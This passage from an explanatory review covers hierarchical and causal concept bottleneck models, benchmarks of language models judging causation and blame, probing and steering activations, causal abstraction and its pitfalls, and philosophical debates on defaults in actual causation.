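The hierarchy therefore lowers performance by at most two percentage points. The sub-concept scores cover only the features that matched a concept on a list the researchers had prepared and held back, so they show that the model predicts recognizable sub-concepts well, but not what share of the features are recognizable. For ImageNet, which had no such list, 20 people judged a selection of sub-concepts that a program had named. They accepted the name as an example of the parent concept (or the same thing) 67.9% of the time, against 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept only 54.8% of the time, against 0.9% for random images.

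Correcting a broad concept raised accuracy as much in HiCEM as in the model without a hierarchy. Correcting a discovered sub-concept often raised accuracy too, and on the bird and kitchen datasets it helped more than correcting the same sub-concept in a flat model. Correcting some sub-concepts made no difference or lowered accuracy very slightly.

The rule for these corrections would be awkward for harm, because when a person confirms one positive sub-concept, HiCEM sets its siblings to zero. If "harm" had the sub-concepts "injury" and "financial loss", a lawyer who confirmed Mrs Adler's injury would set "financial loss" to zero, even though she also lost wages. Under the formula, the parent is also present only if one of its known sub-concepts is, which is risky when nobody has a complete list of the ways to harm someone.

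*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds another level, so that "fruit" can contain "apple" and "apple" can contain "red apple". Each feature in the autoencoder's main dictionary gets its own smaller dictionary, which the autoencoder can use only when that feature is active. On a new set of kitchen images with several varieties of apple, potato and pepper, the sub-concept score was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of HiCEM's on all five datasets. Corrections were less reliable, and some lowered accuracy, particularly on the kitchen images. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. Only the kitchen images had true labels for the third level, so there is no evidence yet that the method finds such fine distinctions correctly in real photographs.

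### A tree of decisions and a space with more room

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model arranges the possible answers in a tree and puts a few concepts at each fork. A program averages the CLIP vectors of the images in each class and repeatedly merges the closest classes, so cats are grouped with dogs before they are grouped with lorries. A language model names the branches and proposes concepts, and a statistical procedure picks the most useful ones for each fork. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it. A photograph of a cat goes towards "animal" because of its fur texture, and later towards "cat" because of its whiskers. The concepts on the vehicle branch are not used to separate cats from dogs.

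| | Birds (CUB) | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: accuracy | 65.7% | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| Tree: concepts used per class | 109 | 7 | 92 |
| Flat bottleneck: accuracy | 65.1% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Flat bottleneck: concepts used per class | 358 | 58 | 369 |
| Tree with random phrases: accuracy | 47.1% | 76.5% | 64.9% |
| Flat bottleneck with random phrases: accuracy | 52.2% | 89.2% | 68.8% |

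The tree matches the flat model's accuracy with far fewer concepts, which makes its explanations easier to check. It reduces leakage but doesn't remove it, since random phrases still came within six points of meaningful ones on Tiny ImageNet. The tree is fixed and gives each answer only one place, so slander, which can damage both a person's income and her friendships, would have to go on one branch or the other.

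Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the space in which the concepts lie. In ordinary flat space, a tree soon runs out of room because the number of branches multiplies at every level. In *hyperbolic* space, the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so there is space for all of them. General concepts lie near the centre and have wide cones, while specific concepts lie further out and have narrow ones. An image activates a concept if it falls inside the concept's cone:

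activation = max(0, η − φ / ω)

Here φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is (lower is stricter). If a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off the concepts inside the "animal" cone, such as "dog".

A sensible hierarchy should not activate a child concept without its parent. Uyterlinde and colleagues therefore measure

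consistency = 1 − (active children whose parent is inactive) / (all active children)

If "school" is active in 100 images and "building" is active in 84 of them, consistency is 0.84. The researchers compared their model with a flat model trained on the same 20 million images and adjusted to have the same number of active concepts.

| Strictness η | Scenes (SUN397): flat | Scenes: hyperbolic | ImageNet: flat | ImageNet: hyperbolic |
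|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The hyperbolic model was more consistent at every setting, but on scenes, 83% of its active child concepts still lacked an active parent. The geometry makes such violations rarer but doesn't prevent them, so the bottom row doesn't support Uyterlinde and colleagues' description of the activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". A high consistency score wouldn't prove that the concepts are right either, since a model that finds a school and a building in a picture of a lake is still consistent.

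The hyperbolic model's accuracy advantage is largest when it can use only a few concepts. Limited to 10 concepts on ImageNet, it classified 34.6% of images correctly, compared with about 15% for the flat models. With no limit, its best result was 58.1%, compared with 57.9% for a flat bottleneck built on the same network. Suppressing wrongly active concepts corrected the hyperbolic model's answer in 19% more cases than it corrected the flat model's.

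### Kinds and causes

All of these hierarchies sort things by kind, but the definitions of harm and responsibility need causes. Kidney damage *is a kind of* organ damage, and *is caused by* the high dose. The two relations require different corrections. If a doctor finds that Mrs Adler has no organ damage, it follows logically that she has no kidney damage. If he finds that her kidneys are fine, he should revise the forecast of her recovery but not the record of her dose.

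A flat bottleneck has neither relation, because every concept feeds directly into the answer. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that this invites false conclusions. A model that diagnoses lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" might suggest that cough medicine lowers the risk of cancer. Their own model arranges the concepts in a causal graph, which it builds in stages:

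1. A language model proposes concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP labels the images with them.
2. A standard algorithm looks for links in the data and leaves the direction open where the data can't settle it.
3. A language model with access to relevant documents directs or deletes each open link. It answers every question ten times, and the most frequent answer wins.
4. A neural network learns an equation for each concept, which is a weighted sum of the concept's direct causes. The weights can differ from one input to the next, so the model can also approximate relations that are not simple sums.

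De Felice and colleagues checked the graphs on networks whose true links they knew:

| Network (true links) | Wrong links in a flat bottleneck | Wrong links using data only | Wrong links after the language model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, lung disease (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs, cell signalling (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 |
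| Hailfinder, weather (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on the two smallest networks. Other researchers found that a language model could reproduce one of them, Asia, from its name, so some of that help may have come from memorization.

A causal graph makes it possible to block a path between concepts. One test with photographs of faces used an invented biased manager who considers attractive applicants more qualified, so that attractiveness affects hiring only through "qualified". Setting "qualified" by hand removed all effect of attractiveness on the causal model's hiring decisions. In a flat bottleneck with a linear final layer, the same change raised the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%, because attractiveness also had a direct connection to the answer. The zero effect in the causal model follows from the shape of its graph, so the test shows that the model follows its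 graph, which it would do even if the graph were wrong.

Developers who already have a graph from experts can impose it instead. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this by deleting every connection in the network that the graph doesn't allow. A correction to one concept can then spread to the concepts that depend on it.

None of this reaches the counterfactual level. De Felice and colleagues don't claim to recover the true equations, and they leave counterfactual questions for future work. Their model could estimate how often patients recover on the standard dose, but not whether Mrs Adler would have recovered on it.

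### When can data reveal a hidden hierarchy?

A method can always produce a hierarchy, so it would be good to know when the result is the true one. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, prove a theorem about this. They assume that hidden concepts generate the images, and that higher-level concepts explain why lower-level ones go together. Dogs' eyes and fur are related, for example, because both depend on the breed:

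P(eyes, fur) = Σ P(breed) × P(eyes | breed) × P(fur | breed)

Each breed contributes one simple table of probabilities, in which eyes and fur are independent. The smallest number of such tables that add up to the observed one (its *non-negative rank*) therefore shows how many hidden states are needed to explain the relation. By comparing many groups of features in this way, an algorithm can piece together the hierarchy. The main conditions are roughly these:

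- The image preserves all the information about the lowest-level concepts.
- No low-level concept affects only parts of the image that another one also affects.
- Every combination of concept values has some chance of occurring.
- Each hidden higher-level concept has enough children and other neighbours of its own, and isn't part of a triangle of three directly connected concepts.

*Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (2024) gives a plainer version of the last condition for one type of hierarchy: every hidden concept needs three children with no other parent, plus one further neighbour. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gets a guarantee by comparing classes, if the classes are diverse enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a similar result for hierarchies of concepts behind text.

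In simulations that met the conditions for images, Kong and colleagues recovered the graphs almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98. A more realistic case can easily violate those conditions. In the invented hospital, dose, kidney damage and recovery form a triangle, and some combinations are impossible, such as kidney damage on the standard dose, so the theorem would not apply if those variables were hidden. A strict hierarchy of kinds also violates the third condition if each concept is a yes-or-no variable, because nothing can be a dog without being an animal.

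Even when the theorem applies, the data may not determine the direction of every arrow, certain adjacent levels can merge, and the learned concepts have no names. For example, an algorithm might find a hidden two-state variable that explains why some complaints to a hospital resemble one another. A person would still have to decide whether that variable represents harm, anger or a habit of the clerk who typed up the complaints.

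### From birds to harm

Researchers have developed concept bottleneck models mostly on images. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. Of these papers, 72 use the set of bird photographs in the tables above, 22 use a set of animal images and 21 use a set of celebrities' faces. Nine of the ten most popular datasets consist of images, and five of those nine are medical. TheSkirzyński count's only non-image dataset in the top ten is a collection of restaurant reviews with four concepts, such as the quality of the food.

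Anyone can check whether a picture shows a stripe or a beak. Some parts of harm can be checked in the same way, such as a dose on a chart or damage on a scan, and the medical datasets suggest that a bottleneck could learn them. But harm also depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which is not in the chart. A model could learn to imitate doctors' answers about that comparison, but it would also learn their mistakes. Correcting the model would also require more than checking the data. A doctor who removes "dots" only has to look at the photograph, while a person who changes "should have foreseen it" from 0.4 to 1 is making the judgment that the model was supposed to support.

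The hierarchies depend even more on visible resemblance. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, built an image classifier with two levels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff". They left out "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive, are too vague or can't be seen in a picture. "Harm" is at least as abstract as "animal", and examples of harm such as a broken arm and a lost pension have less in common than a dog and a frog.

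A more promising use is to have a bottleneck read the observable parts from the chart and leave the rest to a written definition, though errors would still accumulate. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a model checks Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A grid is valid only if every row, column and block is correct. If the model misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently, it rejects 24% of valid grids. Strict harm has only three conditions, but they are harder to judge than a row of digits. A program that wrongly rejected each of them 5% of the time would miss about one harm in seven.

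## Do language models use these parts when they judge responsibility?

A language model can extract the parts of a judgment from a written story, and a formal rule can then determine the verdict. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) built one such system, HCR-Reasoner, in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. It answers questions of the form "Did X cause Y?" People's answers to these questions depend on norms and intentions as well as causation, even though the questions don't mention blame.

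In one of the test stories, Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory. Kate, who works in human resources, also knows how to oil them, but it isn't her job. Janet forgets an important machine. Kate notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil it cause the breakdown? HCR-Reasoner works through such a question in three steps:

1. The language model lists the events, notes whether each one happened and in what order, and marks the one that the question is about.
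2. For each possible cause, the model judges whether it was an actual cause as defined by Halpern and Pearl, whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether it was intentional.
3. A fixed rule turns these judgments into a yes or a no.

| What the model found | Answer |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes |
| Sufficient but not necessary | Yes if it came before the other sufficient events. If they were simultaneous, yes if no other event carries more responsibility, judging by norms and intentions |
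| An actual cause, but not sufficient | Yes if it broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, yes only if it contributed more than every other such event, judging by their order |
| None of these | No |

Kate's inaction was necessary for the machine to stop, because it would have kept running if she had oiled it. Her inaction was not sufficient, because Janet could still have oiled the machine. Kate broke no norm, but she knowingly left the machine without oil, so the answer is yes.

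"Intentional" here means that the agent knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad outcome. This combines intention and foreknowledge, which Yu and colleagues keep separate, so intention scores from the two projects should not be mixed. The rule also uses the order of events, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition depends on what happened between them. If Billy throws first but Suzy's faster rock reaches the bottle before his, a model that records only the order of the throws will pick Billy as the cause.

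### How much does a formal rule help?

To test the system, Zhang and his co-authors built HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 questions. They started with stories from published psychology experiments and the participants' yes-or-no answers. They cleaned this set and added some new questions about the same stories, which gave them 163 items. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these six times each, changing the setting but keeping the causal structure and the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the researchers added each step.

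| Model | Plain prompt | Step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |

Identifying the parts made little difference for most of these models until the rule combined them. Telling a model to think step by step did not reliably help either.

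Some of the gain from the rule is built into the test. Zhang and colleagues checked that their rule gives the benchmark's answer for every rewritten story when it receives the correct parts, so a model that filled in every part correctly would score almost 100%. The results show that these models can fill in the parts well enough to benefit from the rule, but not how well the rule would work on stories from other experiments.

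Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%, less than GPT-4 with the rule, but this comparison also needs care. A story counts as a "yes" whether 51% or 100% of the original participants said yes, so a sensible person will often be marked wrong on stories that closely divided the participants.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a model identified causes properly. When Zhang and his co-authors estimated which parts affected each model's accuracy, they found the expected pattern only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4, which scored highest, seemed to depend heavily on whether an event was necessary and very little on whether it was an actual cause. The models never solve structural equations, and the researchers say a formal component should identify actual causes instead. The models they tested are also several generations old.

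### Do models agree with people about responsibility and blame?

HCR-Reasoner makes a model go through the parts, so it doesn't show whether a model uses them when somebody simply asks for a verdict. Yu and his co-authors studied this by giving 32 models the 7,639 questions on which their two psychology experts had agreed.

Of these questions, 4,776 come from short constructed stories, such as the one about the artillery exercise, in which the researchers varied intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation. The other 2,863 come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote those posts as neutral third-person stories. Every story exists in English and Chinese. The questions ask separately how responsible a person is and how much they are to blame, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers.

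The researchers measured agreement by accuracy and, for the constructed stories only, by rank correlation. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the experts' label exactly. Rank correlation compares how the model and the experts order the people in a story, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If the experts give the platoon leader "high", the soldier "low" and the general "no", and a model gives them "medium", "low" and "no", the model's accuracy is two out of three but its rank correlation is 1.

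Grok-4.3 did best, with an accuracy of 58.00% and a rank correlation of 0.627, averaged over both kinds of question and four ways of writing the prompt. The experts had agreed with each other far more often (86.8%), even though their set still included the disputed questions. On responsibility, GPT-5 mini was the most accurate model at 56.9%, compared with 40.9% for always giving the most common answer. Among the 23 open models, larger ones agreed more with the experts. The commercial models included smaller, cheaper versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the strongest current models may do better.

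The models had the most trouble with stories in which people's roles depend on one another. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories about people with no relevant ties, 0.320 in those about chains of command, and 0.231 in those about pairs where one person has to supervise the other, such as a parent and a child. Many real disputes about responsibility, including those in hospitals, involve such relations.

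Naming the five parts in the prompt helped only a little. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 40.5% with a plain prompt, 41.9% with an instruction to analyse the five parts first, and 43.1% with an instruction to reason step by step that named no parts. Even correct values for the parts are of limited use with a poor rule for combining them. Yu and his co-authors gave the correct values to a simple rule they wrote, inspired by Mao and Gratch's program. It matched the experts on 46.9% of the blame questions, more than most of the open models, but on only 33.5% of the responsibility questions, less than the program that always gave the most common answer. The rule was at a disadvantage because it counted any part with no recorded value as absent, and almost half of the questions had no value for voluntariness.

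### Finding a part in a model's activations

A model could give the right verdict without distinguishing the five parts, for example by copying verdicts from similar stories in its training data. To find out more, Yu and his co-authors looked inside five models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. A probe for obligation works as follows:

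1. The model reads a story, reasons about it and gives a verdict. The researchers record the activations, *z*, at the point where it is about to produce the word "high", "medium", "low" or "no".
2. They label each recording with 1 if the person in question had a duty to prevent the outcome, and 0 if not.
3. They fit a weight for each activation and a constant *b*, so that the formula *p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*) gives values near 1 for people with a duty and near 0 for people without one. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model itself does not change.
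4. They test the probe on stories that it has not seen.

Suppose a model has only two activations, 3 and 1, and a probe has the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the constant −1. The probe's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.6. Applying σ to this score gives a probability of 0.83 that the person had a duty.

For the constructed stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of event, such as traffic accidents and drownings, and tested it on an eighth. A probe that had learned only that lifeguards have duties would fail on a story about a laboratory. The test score is the average of two success rates, one for people with the property and one for people without it, so guessing gives 50%.

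Intention and obligation were the easiest parts to read from the activations, with scores close to 90% in the three larger models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied from model to model. The average score over all parts and layers was 71.1%, and it was 73.8% with activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Much of the information is therefore available as soon as the model has processed the story.

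Three controls checked what the probes had learned:

- *Shuffled labels.* Probes trained on randomly rearranged labels scored close to 50%, so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.
- *Compressed activations.* Probes that saw the activations squeezed at random into 64 numbers generally did worse.
- *Wording only.* A classifier that saw only short strings of letters from the story did worse than the probes in most layers of the three larger models. In the two smallest models, the advantage was less consistent, so some of those probes may have picked up little more than the wording.

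### Shifting a part and watching the verdict

To test whether a part affects the verdict, the researchers *shifted* the activations along the probe's direction, which is its list of weights scaled to length 1. In the small example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting three times this changes the activations from (3, 1) to (1.2, −1.4). The probe's score falls from 1.6 to −1.4, and its probability of a duty falls from 0.83 to 0.20. The model then continues from the changed activations. If the model relies on something like duty, its verdict should be milder.

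Yu and his co-authors first removed from each probe's direction whatever overlapped with the other probes' directions, so that shifting intention would not also shift foreknowledge. Attribution theory predicts that strengthening any of the five parts raises the verdict and weakening it lowers the verdict. Both shifts had to move verdicts of "low" and "medium" as predicted, but only one was required for "no", which cannot go lower, and "high", which cannot go higher. The researchers compared each result with the model's original verdict, with the result of an equally large shift in a random direction, and with the result of a shift along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. A combination of part, layer, model and question type passed if significantly more than half of the verdicts moved as predicted in all three comparisons.

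| Part | Where it passed |
|---|---|
| Intention and obligation | All five models and both question types, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
| Voluntariness | All five models, but only in some middle layers |
| Foreknowledge | Both question types in the Llama models, only responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Controllability | A few isolated layers |

At 60% of the way through the model, 33 of the 50 combinations passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 in the final layer. A model may still use a part when a combination fails, since the probe may have found a poor direction or the shift may have been too small.

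These successes are limited to five models that are small by current standards, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the tests for intention and obligation, but it matched the experts on only about 14% of the responsibility questions, and its ranking of people by blame was almost unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0.009). A model's verdicts can therefore respond to intention and obligation in the expected direction even when the model judges blame very poorly.

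Some of the effects also have a simpler possible explanation. When a model is about to write "high", its activations must already contain something that leads to "high". If people with a duty usually get "high", a probe for duty could partly learn to detect the coming verdict, and a shift along the probe's direction would change the verdict without involving duty. Removing what the probes have in common should reduce this problem. The researchers also made the shift at the end of the prompt, long before the verdict, and still found effects in several models, mainly the Llamas, though these effects were patchy.

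### Why readable does not mean used

A model's activations can contain information that has no influence on its answers. For example, a hypothetical network with only two activations might classify whether someone is to blame for a patient's death. The first activation is *K* + *D* and the second is *K* − *D*, where *K* is 1 if the person knew of the danger and *D* is 1 if the person had a duty to act. The network outputs "to blame" if the first activation is above 1.5, and the second has no effect on the output.

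In case A, a doctor had a duty but did not know of the danger, so the two activations are 1 and −1. In case B, a visitor knew of the danger but had no duty, so they are 1 and 1. In cases like these, the second activation perfectly tracks whether the person knew, so a probe would find it at once, but changing that activation never changes the verdict.

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter way to test what a network does. Somebody first writes down a simple causal model of how the network might reach its answers. The question is then whether the network behaves like that model, including when somebody intervenes on its internal steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the requirement as

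τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the simple model, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ maps the network's state to the simple model's variables, and ω maps the intervention to one on the simple model. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same result as applying ω to the intervention and then running the simple model with it.

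The usual intervention is to run the network on two inputs, replace part of its state on the first with the corresponding part from the second, and let it finish. In the simple model of the invented network, a person is to blame if *K* and *D* are both 1. If we put the visitor's knowledge into the doctor's case, the person both had a duty and knew, so the network should now assign blame.

| What we run | First activation | Second activation | Verdict |
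|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, the doctor | 1 | −1 | not to blame |
| Case B, the visitor | 1 | 1 | not to blame |
| A with B's first activation | 1 | −1 | not to blame |
| A with B's second activation | 1 | 1 | not to blame |
| A with B's value of *K* | 2 | 0 | to blame |

Swapping either activation alone does not change the verdict, because each one mixes knowledge and duty. To swap only knowledge, we first separate the two by taking *K* as half the sum of the activations and *D* as half their difference. We then combine *K* = 1 from the visitor with *D* = 1 from the doctor and convert them back into activations (2 and 0). The network gives the predicted verdict, which is blame. Copying the visitor's verdict could not have produced this result, since neither person was to blame in the original cases. This makes a swap more informative than a shift that only pushes the verdict up or down.

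The formula that separates *K* from *D* is an *alignment map*. In a real network nobody knows this map in advance, so researchers train it to make as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. They report the share of successful swaps on new pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural simple model judges each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find this model in the network by assigning groups of activations to its steps, but they found it after rotating the activation space.

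### Can almost any network pass?

If researchers may choose the alignment map freely, causal abstraction loses its force. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map makes *any* network match *any* simple model of a task, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every input leaves a different state in every layer, so no information is lost.
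- Every output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network has enough activations to represent the simple model's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If each state reveals the whole input, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs used in the swap, computes the simple model's answer, and selects a state that makes the network output that answer. The researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

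The researchers also found such maps in practice. They used the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The simple model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible, non-linear map, 100% of the swaps had the predicted effect even in untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A claim that a model "implements" some theory of blame would mean little if an untrained model could pass the same test.

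One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the same experiments, linear maps became more successful roughly as the model learned the task, and they were nearly perfect only once it was fully trained. But allowing only simple maps rests on the assumption that networks store concepts as directions in the space of activations, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in more complicated ways. The dilemma in the title is that researchers may miss those concepts if they allow only simple maps, but may find things that aren't there if they allow complicated ones.

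Another reply is to test the map on new material. Under the theorem, a suitable map exists, but it may not be possible to learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, most of its success disappeared. Geiger and his co-authors argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach such questions, and that the choice of permitted maps depends on the purpose of the explanation. Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program.

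Geiger and his co-authors list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be capable of being wrong. For foreknowledge, the third condition means that part of a model could wrongly indicate that a doctor knew of a danger, and that this error would help explain why the model blamed him. The probes used by Yu and his co-authors address the first condition, and their shifts address part of the second. They could test the third by checking whether the model's verdict is wrong in the matching direction in stories where a probe gives the wrong value.

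Passing the swaps also doesn't show which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even agreement between a network and a simple model under all corresponding interventions may not show this.

### When simple maps fail too

Restricting the maps doesn't completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model writes. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the unrelated direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping the combined quantity between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model had a rule that women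 take plural verbs.

The same trick works on real models without an added neuron. The researchers found a map that made Pythia 1B, a small language model, appear to follow this absurd rule. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one. Since 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, putting the second sum's "no carry" into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps often worked with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

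To check whether the model used what the map had found, Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions from its activations. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed the dimensions to add, even though they were enough to control the answer. Pure rotations did not find the carry, but the researchers prove that rotations can also give misleading results of this kind under stricter conditions.

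They suspect that shifting activations along a probe's direction can also mislead, if the direction affects an unrelated output. Yu and his co-authors used random and shuffled controls, which show that the direction matters, but not that the model itself uses it to get from a duty to a verdict. Deleting the duty direction would help test this. If a model's verdicts on Mrs Adler's doctor and a passing visitor normally differ because only the doctor had a duty, the deletion should bring the two verdicts closer together. If the verdicts didn't change, the model probably doesn't depend on that direction, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

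## What do formal definitions leave unsettled?

Even if a program had correct equations, accurate measurements and a true account of what everybody knew and intended, and applied a formal definition without error, people could still reject its verdict. Philosophers give several reasons to expect this, involving causal structure, unforeseen cases, the values implicit in ordinary words and the concept of harm itself.

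### Same equations, different verdicts

An assassin plans to poison a man's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, and the man drinks it and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause his survival, since there was no poison to counteract.

Let *N* be 1 if the assassin adds no poison, *B* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and *V* be 1 if the man survives. Then *V* = max(*N*, *B*), and all three variables are 1. The forest fire that either lightning or a match could start has the same equation and values. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, the lightning and the match each caused the fire, so the antidote caused the man's survival. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning, the match and the antidote are each part of a cause.

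Hall (2007), in *Structural equations and causation*, considers this kind of problem the most philosophically interesting one for structural equations. The argument runs as follows:

1. A definition that uses only the equations and the context must give the same verdict whenever those are the same.
2. In some pairs of cases they are the same, but one event is a cause and its counterpart is not.
3. Therefore no such definition is right about every case.

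Hall traces the problem to the equations, which don't distinguish a system's default state from a departure from it. If a neighbourhood patrol stops a burglar one night and no burglar comes on another, the family sleeps well both nights, but the patrol is the cause only on the first. Harm raises the same difficulty, which is why the golf club and missing tip examples needed different defaults.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) supply the missing information by ranking scenarios according to how normal they are, though some may be impossible to compare. They then add a clause to AC2 requiring that the scenario used to show that the outcome depends on the cause be at least as normal as what actually happened.

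| Case | What happened | Scenario that shows dependence | At least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Lightning, match, fire | No lightning, no match, no fire | yes |
| Antidote | No poison, antidote, survival | Poison, no antidote, death | not comparable |

Lightning and dropped matches are both unusual, so a scenario without them is more normal than the actual one. In the antidote case, each scenario contains one unusual act and neither is ranked as more unusual than the other, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

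The ranking can also represent disagreements between people who accept the same equation. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them. Halpern and Hitchcock match four philosophical positions on omissions to four rankings:

| Position | Ranking | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
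|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Watering is less normal than what happened | no |
| Omissions are full causes | Watering is about as normal as cool weather, and at least as normal as what happened | yes, and so is every other neighbour's |
| Omissions are second-class causes | Watering is at least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | yes, but a worse one than the heat |
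| It depends on duty | Watering is at least as normal as what happened only if the neighbour was supposed to do it | only if she was supposed to water them |

The patch works less well with the 2015 definition than with the 2005 one, which Halpern and Hitchcock start from. Under the 2005 definition, a modeller can show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by using a scenario in which neither child throws, which is normal. The 2015 definition requires the scenario in which Billy throws at a standing bottle and misses, although he never misses. Unless the modeller judges this to be at least as normal as two children throwing rocks, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

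### Does the ranking hide a judgment?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, object that defaults "come close to a free parameter", which lets a theorist get whatever result she wants. "Normal" can mean frequent, morally right, legal or in working order, and these meanings can conflict.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the ranking may be subjective. They reply that the equations are objective once somebody has chosen suitable variables, and that only the verdict about actual causes depends on norms. They also think people can give reasons for a ranking, as a lawyer would have to in court.

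Evidence suggests that people's judgments about causes depend on norms. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment and found a smaller gap (4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7). When the professor was also allowed to take pens, the assistant's rating was slightly higher than the professor's.

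Blanchard and Schaffer think the concept of cause contains no norms, and that such results reveal a bias in how people apply it. Designers of a program that assigns blame have a practical reason to agree. If the program uses duties to rank scenarios when it looks for causes, and then checks separately whether a duty was broken, it counts the same broken rule twice.

Some norms can't go into the ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" doesn't help, because we have to know who caused the problem before we know who broke the rule. "Do no harm" has the same defect, so a hospital would need more specific rules, such as one requiring a doctor to check every chart.

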